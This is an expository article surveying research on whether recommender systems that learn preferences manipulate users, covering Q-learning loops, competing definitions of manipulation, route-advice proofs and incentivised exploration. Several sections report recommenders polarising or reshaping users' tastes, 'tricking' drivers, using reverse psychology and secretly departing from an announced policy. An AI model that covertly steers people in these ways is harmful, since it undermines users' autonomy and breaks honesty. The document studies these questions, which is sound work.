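# Non-manipulative recommendation by AI systems that learn human preferences

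## How recommenders learn what people want, and what counts as manipulating them

A recommender system is a program that suggests options to people, such as the next song on a streaming service, a story in a news feed or a route across town. The person remains free to choose something else. Most recommenders start with little information about what a user likes and infer it from behaviour such as plays, skips, clicks and purchases. But the suggestions that produce this evidence can also change what the user likes. For example, someone who hears a lot of jazz may come to like it. A recommender can therefore do well on its own measure either by learning what the user wants or by shifting the user towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Worries about manipulation mostly concern the second.

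Learning what people want is hard. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that both can mislead. People misreport what they like, their answers depend on how a question is worded, and their choices show only what they picked from the options available.

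### One turn of the loop

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that chooses tracks using the listener's history. The history records which tracks the listener has heard, how much of each they played, which ones they liked, and whether they searched for a track or the service suggested it. The service picks one track from the catalogue, and the listener plays it through, skips it or presses "like". The service scores the response by giving one point for a like plus a tenth of the fraction played, so a liked track heard to the end scores 1.1 and a track abandoned halfway without a like scores 0.05. It then adds the track and the response to the history, which changes its estimate of the listener, and picks again.

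The suggestion also changes the listener, but the log has no separate entry for that change. Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) formally describes the loop as a state (the user together with the history), an action (the suggested item), a reward (the user's feedback) and a transition (the suggestion's effect on the state). In the music system the state is only the history, so a change of taste shows up late and indirectly, as a different pattern of plays and skips.

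That makes the log ambiguous. Suppose a listener's jazz plays double over a month. The service may have discovered a taste the listener already had, the listener may have changed, or the service may have taught the listener to behave in whatever way scores best. Ashton and Franklin argue that these explanations become difficult to tell apart once a recommender keeps retraining on its own users, and that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable.

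### Rewards, Q-values and planning ahead

The scoring rule in the music example is a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Designers choose it as a stand-in for something they cannot measure directly, such as whether people enjoy the service. Researchers also use the term for a rule that represents what a person wants. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from differences between the designers' reward function and the person's.

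Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by reward. The program observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to raise the total reward it can expect. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry, a Q-value, is the current estimate of how much reward will follow if the program takes that action in that situation and chooses as well as it can from then on. After every try the program corrects one entry. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, gives the correction as:

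Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next situation; the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the surprise, meaning what the try turned out to be worth minus the old estimate. The learning rate η is the fraction of the surprise added to the old estimate. Suppose the entry for "play this jazz track now" is 0.5, the listener hears the track out and likes it (r = 1.1), and the highest entry in the row for s′ is 0.6. With γ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, the try was worth 1.1 + 0.54 = 1.64, the surprise is 1.14, and the entry rises from 0.5 to 0.614.

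A program that always took the action with the highest entry in its table would never discover that it had underrated another action. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the program acts at random with some small probability ε. If it keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the table provably converges to the correct values. When a recommender explores, some of its suggestions are guesses, and it may have made a bad one only to learn whether the user would like it.

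The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the program plans. If γ is zero, the program counts only the immediate reward, and Murphy calls such a program myopic. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so rewards matter over roughly the next ten tracks.

Many working recommenders optimize for immediate or short-term responses. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as greedy one-step models that rank items by the predicted chance of a click or similar response. Since March 2025, Spotify has run a contextual bandit whose reward is short-term engagement, according to *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025). A contextual bandit is a learner that assumes its suggestions earn rewards but don't influence the next situation, so it doesn't model how a listener's taste shifts in response. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that people may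 use a service for months or years, while the industry commonly trains on the chance of a brief engagement. It describes work at Spotify that instead forecasts how strong a listening habit an item will lead to. Such a system earns its reward by changing the listener's habits, though the change may be welcome.

How far ahead a recommender plans matters for manipulation because some kinds of influence take time. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that no recommender can get a person addicted in a single step, but a capable one that plans over many steps could do so gradually. In a simple simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021), a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise its simulated users. Planning only a short way ahead doesn't guarantee safety, because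 clickbait is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that repeated retraining and tuning can push even a one-step system towards long-run influence if that raises profits. They note the irony that platforms became interested in long-term rewards partly to get rid of clickbait.

### What makes a suggestion manipulative

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence. Work on recommenders contains at least four ways of measuring manipulation, and they measure different things.

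One test of manipulation is whether the user would follow the suggestion. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) models drivers who receive route advice as Q-learners. Each driver has a table with a row for each possible recommendation, such as "the app recommends the upper road", and learns from experience which road works best after each one. A driver who keeps meeting jams on the upper road after the app recommends it will learn to take another road when given that advice. Carissimo and colleagues call the recommender manipulative, in a narrow sense, if it knows this and gives the advice anyway. This test is attractive because it requires no view about what is good for the driver, but for the same reason it misses harmful suggestions that users happily follow.

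Harm is the more obvious candidate. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires an estimate of what would have happened without the action. Using the person's starting point instead works poorly, because a news reader who becomes better informed would then count as harmed. It is also unclear whose harm counts. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) considers a music service rewarded for the number of listens, and raises the question of whether steering listeners away from certain bands would be fair to the bands.

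The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, think outcomes alone are not enough to judge manipulation. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it undermines a person's capacity to reason, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the result goes against the person's interests. In their experiments, how often a language model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A recommender could therefore pass a test of its methods but fail a test of its effects, or the reverse.

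A stricter definition counts any significant change in what the user wants as manipulation. This seems too broad, because almost every system that interacts with people influences them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it left its students' beliefs unchanged. People can also ask to be influenced. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. They conclude that a recommender has to learn people's preferences about their own preferences.

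A more careful version counts only change beyond a no-action baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. But for a news feed, doing nothing could mean showing random stories, showing stories in order of date, using a competitor's feed, or having no platform at all. And if people would have grown more polarised without the recommender, this measure treats that drift as the standard.

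Some definitions of manipulation require secrecy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". The reasoning is that people cannot consent to, or resist, an influence they do not notice. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for language models, likewise defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation in pursuit of the manipulator's goals. Ashton and Franklin disagree, arguing that a person can be manipulated while fully aware of it. Ordinary usage gives them some support. The list of tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging, which people usually notice.

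Carroll and colleagues organise the debate about manipulation along four dimensions, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A person who is aware has been persuaded if they agree and coerced if they do not. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

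Incentives and intent concern the recommender. A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking for a path from the system's actions through the person to the reward. In the music service, one such path runs from a suggestion through the listener's taste to likes on later tracks. If γ is zero, later likes do not count toward the objective, so it no longer includes that path. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with too little data or capacity may never act on its incentive, and an untrained system could, by an unlikely chance, behave manipulatively without one.

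If the definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a random exploratory suggestion that happened to be covert and harmful would count as manipulation, which seems wrong for an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They make no claim about machine minds. One formal version that they review has three conditions: the system performed the action, it had an alternative, and no alternative was better according to the system's own model of the world and utility function. This version is hard to apply because many systems have no explicit model that an outsider could read.

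### The doctor and the smoker

A doctor urges a patient to stop smoking. The patient has heard this advice at every visit, enjoys smoking and plans to continue. The doctor knows this, repeats the advice and shows the patient a photograph of a diseased lung.

Whether a doctor manipulates a patient by advising them to quit smoking depends on the definition of manipulation. If the test is whether the patient would follow the advice, the doctor is manipulating, because the doctor knows the patient has learned to disregard it. If manipulation requires harm or secrecy, the doctor is not manipulating, because quitting would benefit the patient and the doctor hides nothing. If any change in what the patient wants counts, the doctor is at least trying to manipulate, since the aim is for the patient to stop wanting cigarettes. If intent alone is enough, the doctor is manipulating, because the doctor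 certainly means to change the patient's behaviour.

The photograph is a harder case. The encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes drawing attention to something a person fears and heightening that fear. Yet Carroll and colleagues cite graphic smoking warnings as influence that does not unambiguously seem manipulative, even though the warnings tell smokers nothing new. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution by separating whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. The first judgment depends on how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities and whether it targets the individual, and the second comes only afterward. On that approach, the photograph could be mildly manipulative and still justified.

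Most people would probably side with the doctor, which suggests that neither refusal nor preference change fully defines manipulation. Both are still useful in proofs, because a theorist can compute them from a model of the user without deciding what is good for anyone.

The doctor example also shows how an honest suggestion, which can be mistaken, differs from a trick. The doctor's advice is honest because it names the option that the doctor, on the best information available, would like the patient to take. If the doctor had recommended nicotine gum without knowing that the patient tried it last year and threw it away, the advice would have been mistaken but still honest. But suppose the doctor has noticed that this patient does the opposite of whatever anyone says, and remarks, "You'll never manage it, so carry on smoking." That suggestion is deliberately misaligned, because the doctor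 makes it expecting and wanting the patient to reject it.

We can judge a music service's suggestions by its model of the listener, much as we judge a person's advice by their sincerity. If a child borrows the account and the service then suggests nursery rhymes to the parent, it has made a mistake. If it plays a track that its model predicts the listener will skip, because a skip raises the chance of a like on the next track, the suggestion is deliberately misaligned. But a definition based only on what the adviser knows would put the doctor's sincere plea in the same class as the trick, because the doctor also expects a refusal.

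Non-manipulative recommendation raises four questions. How does an honest suggestion differ from a deliberately misaligned one? Does a recommender always have a non-manipulative suggestion to give? How can designers build a recommender that does not manipulate? How can its suggestions bring user and system into agreement while both are still learning?

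## Proofs about users who learn whether to follow advice

Some users have learned to reject every suggestion a recommender could make. If manipulation means knowingly giving advice that the user will not follow, then any suggestion from a recommender that understands such a user is manipulative. The proof takes only a few lines. Its assumptions, and what happens to such a user over time, are more interesting.

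### Suggestions as rows of a table

In the route-advice model of Carissimo and colleagues, each driver has a Q-table with a row for every possible recommendation and a column for every road. The driver takes the road with the highest entry in the row for the recommendation received, apart from an occasional random choice, and then updates only the entry for the road taken. The recommender chooses which row the driver reads, but it cannot edit the entries or close a road.

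These drivers have no built-in tendency to obey, but the recommender knows every entry in every driver's table. Carissimo and colleagues concede that a recommender will not know this much in practice and treat it as the best case for a recommender.

Carissimo and colleagues chose learners of this kind because recommendations make no difference to the traffic pattern that a very large number of perfectly rational drivers settle into on a shared road network. They find that hard to believe of real roads, where Google Maps and Waze clearly influence traffic.

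The formal definitions apply when there is exactly one recommendation per road, so that each recommendation s names a road. Write Q(s, a) for the driver's entry for road a after hearing s. The recommendation is aligned if

s = argmax Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over all roads a. In words, the driver who hears s rates s highest. Otherwise the recommendation is misaligned. It is manipulative, in the narrow sense, if the recommender knows that it is misaligned and gives it anyway.

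These definitions allow a table in which no row has its own road as the favourite, and one such table is enough to prove the claim. In such a table every suggestion is misaligned, so a recommender that knows the table and has to make a suggestion must manipulate in the narrow sense.

### A driver who does the opposite

Suppose there are two roads, A and B, and each entry is the negative of a travel time in hours, so higher is better.

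| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing "A" | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| After hearing "B" | −1.5 | −1.6 |

This driver does the opposite of whatever the recommender suggests. A driver could learn to do this if an app had sent everyone down road A and jammed it, then done the same with road B.

The share of such drivers depends on their history, but a rough count suggests that they are not rare. If each row's favourite road were picked at random, 1 in 4 drivers would have no aligned suggestion when there are two roads, and 8 in 27 when there are three. The share approaches 37% as the number of roads grows.

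Now suppose the recommender's goal is to get the driver to take A. Reverse psychology works at once, because a driver who hears "B" takes A. If the trip on A takes 1.2 hours, the learning rate is 0.5, and the driver counts only the current trip (γ = 0), the entry for A in the "B" row rises from −1.5 to −1.35. This strengthens the driver's habit of taking A after hearing "B" and teaches the driver nothing about what to do after hearing "A".

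### How experience can repair alignment

The recommender can instead say "A", in which case the driver refuses and takes B. If B has a jam and the trip takes two hours, the entry for B in the "A" row falls halfway from −1.5 to −2, to −1.75. Road A, still at −1.6, is now the favourite in that row, although the driver has not tried it. The next time the recommender says "A", the suggestion is aligned.

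If B takes the 1.5 hours that the driver expected, no entry changes, however often the system recommends A. Only exploration can then change the driver's behaviour, so a driver who never explores will refuse the advice forever. A driver who picks a road at random on one trip in ten will take A about once in twenty trips. If that trip takes 1.2 hours, the entry for A rises from −1.6 to −1.4, which is higher than the entry for B, and "A" becomes aligned.

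The non-existence claim therefore describes a driver at one moment. According to Carissimo and colleagues, a suggestion to such a driver may still establish alignment as the driver learns. In the example, this happens when the driver refuses the advice and does badly, or follows it by chance and does well. Until then, every "A" is a suggestion that the recommender knows the driver will refuse, so establishing alignment this way is manipulation in the narrow sense. One recommender that Carissimo and colleagues built allows this manipulation but gives aligned suggestions whenever it can. It sends all drivers who have no aligned suggestion the same recommendation, the one with the largest average effect on drivers' entries.

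Alignment gained in this way does not prove that the advice was good. How long a trip takes depends on the other drivers' routes, which the recommender also influences. It could cause the two-hour jam by sending enough of them down B, and the driver would then learn from that jam to follow "A". To weaken a driver's preference for a road that is bad for traffic as a whole, Carissimo and colleagues' method picks the row in which the next trip will lower that road's entry most. They describe this as "tricking" drivers into rating the road worse than it is.

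A recommender that also controlled the rewards could repair alignment much faster. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, study teachers who want a Q-learner to adopt a particular policy. One of their teachers chooses the situation and the reward but cannot override the student's action. They prove that, with A actions available, this teacher needs on average at most A − 1 visits to a situation, even if the student starts by ranking the desired action last. When the student never explores, the teacher punishes the student's current favourite at each visit so that it drops below the desired action. With two roads, one visit is enough. A route recommender has no comparable guarantee, because it chooses the situation but traffic sets the reward.

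Zhang and colleagues allow the teacher to have any target policy, even one that is not the best for the student. They note that the mathematics resembles that of data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds a learner bad examples. The fact that a student quickly comes to follow a teacher therefore doesn't show that the teacher is honest.

Experience can also fail to teach users whether to follow advice. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a professional who supervises a machine's recommendations, for example on whether to perform a biopsy. The professional finds out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act, in this case by performing the biopsy. In some situations, the professional never stops hesitating and regularly overrules the machine without ever dismissing it altogether. The professional may also come to believe, wrongly, that the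 machine is the better judge.

Good results can even reduce trust. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) models trust as rising after a recommendation if the worker then loses more than a threshold amount of health, and falling otherwise. A worker who follows the advice and stays well may trust the system less the next time, presumably because the warning looks unnecessary, while one who ignores it and suffers for it trusts the system more, as the driver did after the jam on B.

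### When trust depends on what the user already believes

In the route model, a driver judges advice by results. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, consider a user who judges it by whether it sounds right. The user follows a recommendation with probability t, the current level of trust, and otherwise acts on a policy of their own. Some options belong to the user's "trust set", which can be read as the options the user already considers plausible. Trust is

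t = α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. Recommending an option inside the trust set adds one to α, and recommending one outside it adds one to β. Trust therefore starts at a half, and three unwelcome suggestions in a row cut it to a fifth. How well the suggestions would have worked makes no difference.

The upper confidence bound method, a standard way to explore, does badly with such a user. It tries the option whose value could plausibly be highest, so early on it recommends many poor options. Cai and Zhang construct a case in which this drives trust almost to zero, after which the user ignores the recommender for the rest of the interaction. The regret over H rounds, meaning the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option, is then at least a constant times H/√(log H), so it grows almost as fast as if the recommender had learned nothing.

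In the proposed remedy, the recommender first suggests all the options equally often and infers from the user's compliance which ones are in the trust set. It then explores only those options. With K options, regret grows roughly as √(KH), which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

The guarantee requires the trust set to contain a best option. If the user's prejudices exclude every best option, the method will stop suggesting those options, even though the user most needs to hear them. Although the model offers a way to keep a user's trust, it has no way to correct a user who trusts the wrong things.

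### What the non-existence claim assumes

The claim that some users have no non-manipulative suggestion assumes that the recommender must always suggest something. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows for a machine that can defer, advising only when it matters most. A silent recommender suggests no road, so in the route model its silence cannot be misaligned, and a recommender that may stay silent can always avoid manipulating in the narrow sense. This solution is somewhat unsatisfying, because drivers would learn a row for silence as well, and a recommender could time its silences to steer them.

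The claim also requires users who can learn to do the opposite of what the system recommends. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), users follow advice with a fixed probability θ and otherwise stick to their usual practice. Recommending B can only make these users more likely to choose B, so reverse psychology doesn't work on them.

The best advice can still differ from the best decision. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 minutes if the driver also follows the next instruction and 60 minutes if not, while the main road takes 30. If the driver follows that instruction with probability θ, the shortcut takes 60 − 40θ minutes on average. That beats the main road only if θ is above 0.75, so the recommender should suggest the main road to a driver who follows two instructions in three. This advice isn't a trick, because it is meant to be followed exactly.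 Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if an algorithm ignores this problem, even rare departures from its advice can make the results arbitrarily worse than both its own plan and the user's old practice.

The biggest assumption is that users judge a suggestion only by their past experience of it. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, study users who know how the recommender chooses. The recommender announces a probability distribution x over combinations of actions, draws one combination, and privately tells each user their part. If no user can gain by disobeying, given what the suggestion reveals about everyone else's, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. For every user i, suggested action a and alternative a′, this requires

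Σ x(a, b) [ uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b) ] ≤ 0,

where the sum is over everything the other users might hear, b, and uᵢ is user i's payoff.

For example, suppose two drivers want to avoid sharing a road, and a coin toss decides which of them hears "A" and which hears "B". A driver who hears "A" knows that the other has heard "B", so switching would mean sharing a road, and both do best to follow the advice. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one correlated equilibrium, so an incentive-compatible recommendation always exists for users like these. The contrarian driver might refuse the same suggestion, because that driver infers its meaning from past trips and doesn't know about the coin toss.

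The recommender can approach such an equilibrium without knowing what the users want, by observing only whether they follow its suggestions. Alanqary and colleagues give an algorithm for which the users' total incentive to disobey grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. When users refuse early suggestions, it is usually because the recommender did not yet know what they would prefer and made a mistake, but their refusals also give it information about their preferences. Surprisingly, users who always pick their best alternative reveal less than users who sometimes settle for any alternative better than the suggestion. The recommender can use the second group's choices to recover everything about their preferences that affects how they play.

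### How far signals can steer

Being able to avoid manipulation is separate from being able to steer. Carissimo and colleagues call a road reachable if it is the favourite in at least one row of the driver's table, because the recommender can then send the driver there by choosing that row. The steering potential is the share of roads that are reachable.

Two theorems describe what happens as the number of possible recommendations grows. The first is that adding a recommendation never makes a road unreachable, because it adds a row to the table without changing the favourite road in any old row. The second assumes that a given road has some fixed chance p > 0 of being the favourite in each new row. After m rows, the chance that the road is still unreachable is (1 − p)^m, which tends to zero, so in the limit the recommender can induce any action. With three roads and p equal to one third,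 the chance that a given road is unreachable is about 30% with three possible recommendations and under 2% with ten.

This would work even if the recommendations were colours on a dashboard rather than names of roads, as long as drivers treated the colours as worth learning from. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge a grim interpretation of the result, that confusing people with more signals makes them easier to manipulate.

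The second theorem does not apply to a driver who is sure that one road is best whatever the signal. Both theorems cover only drivers who never explore, and only what the recommender can induce on the next trip. The effect may not last, because if that trip goes badly, the driver's correction may remove the road from the reachable set.

The recommender can send the contrarian driver down either road, even though it has no aligned suggestion to offer. For a driver who takes A regardless of the advice, the suggestion "A" is aligned, but only one of the two roads is reachable and the recommender has no influence. Carissimo and colleagues read alignment as a sign that the user trusts the recommender, but this second driver ignores the suggestion.

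A recommender has to vary its suggestions to steer a driver. If a driver hears "A" before every trip, the driver reads and corrects only the "A" row, and so learns exactly as someone with a one-row table and no recommender would. This holds even if different drivers hear different suggestions, as long as each driver always hears the same one.

This is consistent with the repair of alignment, which also worked by repeating "A". The driver in that example learned only what the roads were like, and the suggestion came to match what the driver had learned. A recommender that repeats good advice can therefore become aligned with a user without steering the user.

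### Testing the definition

The objections in this part are reasoned from the definition and are not published findings, though the central case goes back to Augustine's *On Lying*. Augustine imagines a man who knows that robbers are waiting on a road. He wants to protect a traveller who distrusts him, so he says that the road has no robbers, and the traveller stays away. A second man, who also knows of the robbers, truthfully warns a traveller who distrusts him, hoping that the traveller will disbelieve him and walk into the ambush. Augustine asks which of them lied. The first man did if lying means deliberately saying something false, and the second did if it means intending to deceive.

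If both statements are read as advice to take the road or avoid it, they are manipulative in the narrow sense, because both men know that the traveller will do the opposite. Under the same definition, a third man is also manipulative if he gives sincere advice but expects the traveller to ignore it, like the doctor advising the smoker. So honest but unwelcome advice counts as manipulative, along with reverse psychology.

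Unlike the other two, the sincere man wants the traveller to follow his advice. One could check whether a recommender wants its advice followed by comparing how the action it suggests and the action it expects the user to take score on its own objective. If a recommender wants the contrarian driver to take A, saying "A" passes this check and saying "B" fails. The check does not distinguish the rescuer from the man who sends a traveller to the robbers, because that takes a judgment about harm.

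The definition also permits some advice that it should probably rule out. Suppose a shop on road A pays the recommender to send drivers past it. Road A takes 1.9 hours and B takes 1.2, but a driver who hears "A" rates A at −1.5 and B, mistakenly, at −2. The suggestion "A" is aligned. Each trip lowers the driver's rating of A towards −1.9, but it never falls below −2. Unless the driver explores, the recommender can exploit this false belief forever, wasting 0.7 hours of the driver's time on each trip, without ever manipulating in the narrow sense. Had the driver rated B at −1.6, a single trip would have lowered A to −1.7, and the driver would then have preferred B. So whether experience exposes bad advice can depend on what the user believes about untried options.

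The verdict also depends, oddly, on what the recommendations are called. If "A" and "B" swapped meanings, the contrarian driver's table would become that of a perfectly obedient driver, though the recommender could still send the driver to the same places. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves a similar result for games in which sending a message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Shuffling the messages leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged as long as the listener's interpretation shifts to match. Any equilibrium in which the messages matter therefore has a counterpart in which the sender lies and the outcomes are the same.

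For this reason Sobel separates lying from deception. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false under the accepted meaning of its words. A message is deceptive if the sender expects it to leave the listener's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would. Manipulation in the narrow sense is closer to lying because it also depends on accepted meanings, so a coloured signal that names no road can never be misaligned, however effectively it steers the driver. The shop's recommendation seems closer to deception, at least if some other available message would have corrected the driver's view of B.

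Under Sobel's definition of deception, the sender always has a non-deceptive option, because some available message leaves the listener's beliefs as close to the truth as any other message would. In Augustine's example of a distrustful traveller, that message may be the lie that the road has no robbers.

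## Proofs about recommending options nobody has tried

A recommender learns how good an option is only when somebody tries it. A navigation app, for example, learns the delay on a back road when a driver takes that road. But few people want to be the first to try something that looks worse than their usual choice, even if everyone who comes later would benefit. Getting users to try such options without paying them is the problem of incentivised exploration. It raises a worry about manipulation, because the recommender has to make some suggestions that it expects to be bad for the person who receives them.

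Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry introduced the problem in 2014 and solved it for two options that each give the same result every time. In their model, users arrive one at a time, choose once and never return. The system's only advantage over the current user is its record of how earlier choices turned out. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended the method to more options and to results that vary, as with a restaurant that has good and bad nights.

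These users reason about advice, unlike the drivers who learned by trial what each suggestion was worth. Each user knows the system's policy, their own place in the queue, and the prior, meaning the odds of each option's possible values before any evidence comes in. A recommendation of option a is incentive-compatible if, for every other option b,

E[ value of a − value of b | the system recommends a ] ≥ 0.

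Here E is the average over everything the user does not know, assuming that earlier users followed their recommendations. Mansour and colleagues point out that this condition is stronger than leaving users no worse off than they would be without the system. It also requires that a user who treats the suggestion as evidence and then picks something else never does better on average than by following it.

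### Hiding a bad suggestion among good ones

Suppose option A is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and option B is worth 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. On average A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4, so the first user picks A and the system learns A's value.

If A is worth 0, the second user should try B, and the system recommends it. If A is worth 1, the second user would do better with A, but B might still be worth 2. To find out, the system recommends B with probability e, and A otherwise.

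A second user who hears "B" cannot tell which of these happened. With chance 0.5, A is worth 0 and B is better by 0.4 on average. With chance 0.5e, A is worth 1 and the user is about to lose 0.6 on average. Following the advice is worthwhile if

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5e × 0.6 ≥ 0,

which holds when e is at most 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the user is indifferent, so a cautious designer would choose a slightly smaller number. A user who hears "A" can be sure that A is worth 1 and has no reason to refuse.

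The third user can finish the exploration. By then the system may know that B is worth 2, which is a good reason to recommend it. If e was 2/3, the system can send the third user to B whenever B is still untried, and this user still expects about 0.67 from following the advice, against 0.5 from always choosing A. From the fourth user on, everyone gets the better option, which is worth 0.8 on average. If the system had published every result instead, nobody would have tried B after a good result for A, and later users would have averaged 0.7.

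Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, work out the best schedule for exploring any number of options, under some restrictions on the options' values. The system finishes exploring the more promising options before the less promising ones. For each option, it randomly picks one user who may have to try it, and never picks the same user for two untried options.

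Mansour and colleagues give a more general method, which turns any learning algorithm into an incentive-compatible one. In a technique called hidden exploration, the system lets the algorithm choose for a small random share of users and gives everyone else the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Users can't tell which group they are in, and the suggestions are good often enough to make following them worthwhile.

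### Options that nobody will agree to try

Now suppose A is worth 0.5 or 1. Even at its worst, A beats the 0.4 that users expect from B. The system never has a good reason to send the second user to B, so it can't disguise exploration as a recommendation made for that user's benefit, and the user has no reason to follow advice to try B. But B has a one-in-five chance of being worth 2. If the system could learn B's value, later users would average 1.0, compared with 0.75 without exploration.

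The general condition comes from Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*. They prove that an incentive-compatible system can get users to try option i exactly when, for every other option j,

Pr[ value of j < E[value of i] ] > 0.

Every rival must have some chance of turning out worse than what users expect from i on average. In the first example, A has an even chance of falling below 0.4, and in the second it has no chance of doing so. The proof assumes that the options' values are independent and excludes some degenerate cases.

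The condition is necessary because the first user the system might send to i must be willing to try it. That user knows that nobody has tried i, so they learn nothing about i from the recommendation. They can only infer that the alternatives are worse than they expected, and if no alternative could be bad enough to make i the better choice, they will refuse. An excellent new restaurant could therefore stay empty because people are certain that the old one is decent.

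Exploration can also be possible but slow. Suppose A is again worth 1 or 0, but B is worth 2 with a probability of only 0.02. The system can then send the second user to B in at most 1 of every 24 cases where A is worth 1. Sellke and Slivkins prove a lower bound on how many users the system needs before it can guarantee that somebody has tried B. The bound is the average amount by which B falls short of A, divided by the average amount by which B exceeds A, counting cases with no shortfall or excess as zero. Here that is 0.49/0.03, so the system needs at least 17 users.

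In typical cases the number of users needed grows only polynomially with the number of options, but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, which can be measured by how many past observations a belief is worth. If users are as sure about two options as if they had seen each M times, and they think one is clearly better, the number of users needed grows exponentially in M. If they are that sure about only one option, such as the restaurant where they always eat, most of this growth disappears.

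Sellke and Slivkins show that once the system has enough data on every option, a standard method, Thompson sampling, is incentive-compatible without changes. This method recommends each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best, given the evidence so far. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) also uses carefully tuned initial exploration followed by Thompson sampling, for problems in which an option's value depends linearly on its features.

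### What users have to believe

The proofs assume that users trust the system a great deal. Mansour and colleagues assume that the system commits to a policy in advance and that users believe it keeps to that policy. Users must also either trust that the policy is incentive-compatible or be able to check it. A single user would find it hard to check whether the system keeps to its policy. If the system in the first example announced that e was 2/3 but secretly always sent the second user to B, that user could not detect the deception from hearing "B". Following the advice would then earn the user 0.4 on average, which is less than the user could get by ignoring it.

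Users must also have no other source of information about earlier results. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider a case where each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing the whole history, as when a driver hears a traffic report on the radio. In the A/B example, a user who knew that A was worth 1 would refuse to try B. The system can't tell which users know, so when A is worth 1, "A" is the only suggestion every user would follow.

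Chakarov and colleagues respond by dropping the obedience requirement. In an example much like this one, they show that a system can still learn with little long-run loss if it sends informative messages and allows for users who choose differently. But in other examples with private information, no policy of this kind works.

The assumption that everyone shares a prior, and that the system has access to it, also looks unrealistic. Mansour and colleagues relax it by allowing different priors, as long as they are compatible with the system's. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) describes a system that has no information about users' priors, which may contradict one another. However, users must be unsure of their exact place in the queue.

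The argument uses a measure called swap regret. A system has low swap regret if the users who were recommended any given option would have done almost no better, on average, with any other option. A user who is recommended B, but doesn't know which of the rounds with that recommendation they are in, can expect roughly the average result from those rounds, so following the advice is approximately the best they can do. Ramalingam and colleagues give the example of a customer who knows their place in the queue to within about 500. Each user must also believe that every option has a real chance of being the best by some margin, and that the options' values change slowly, if at all.

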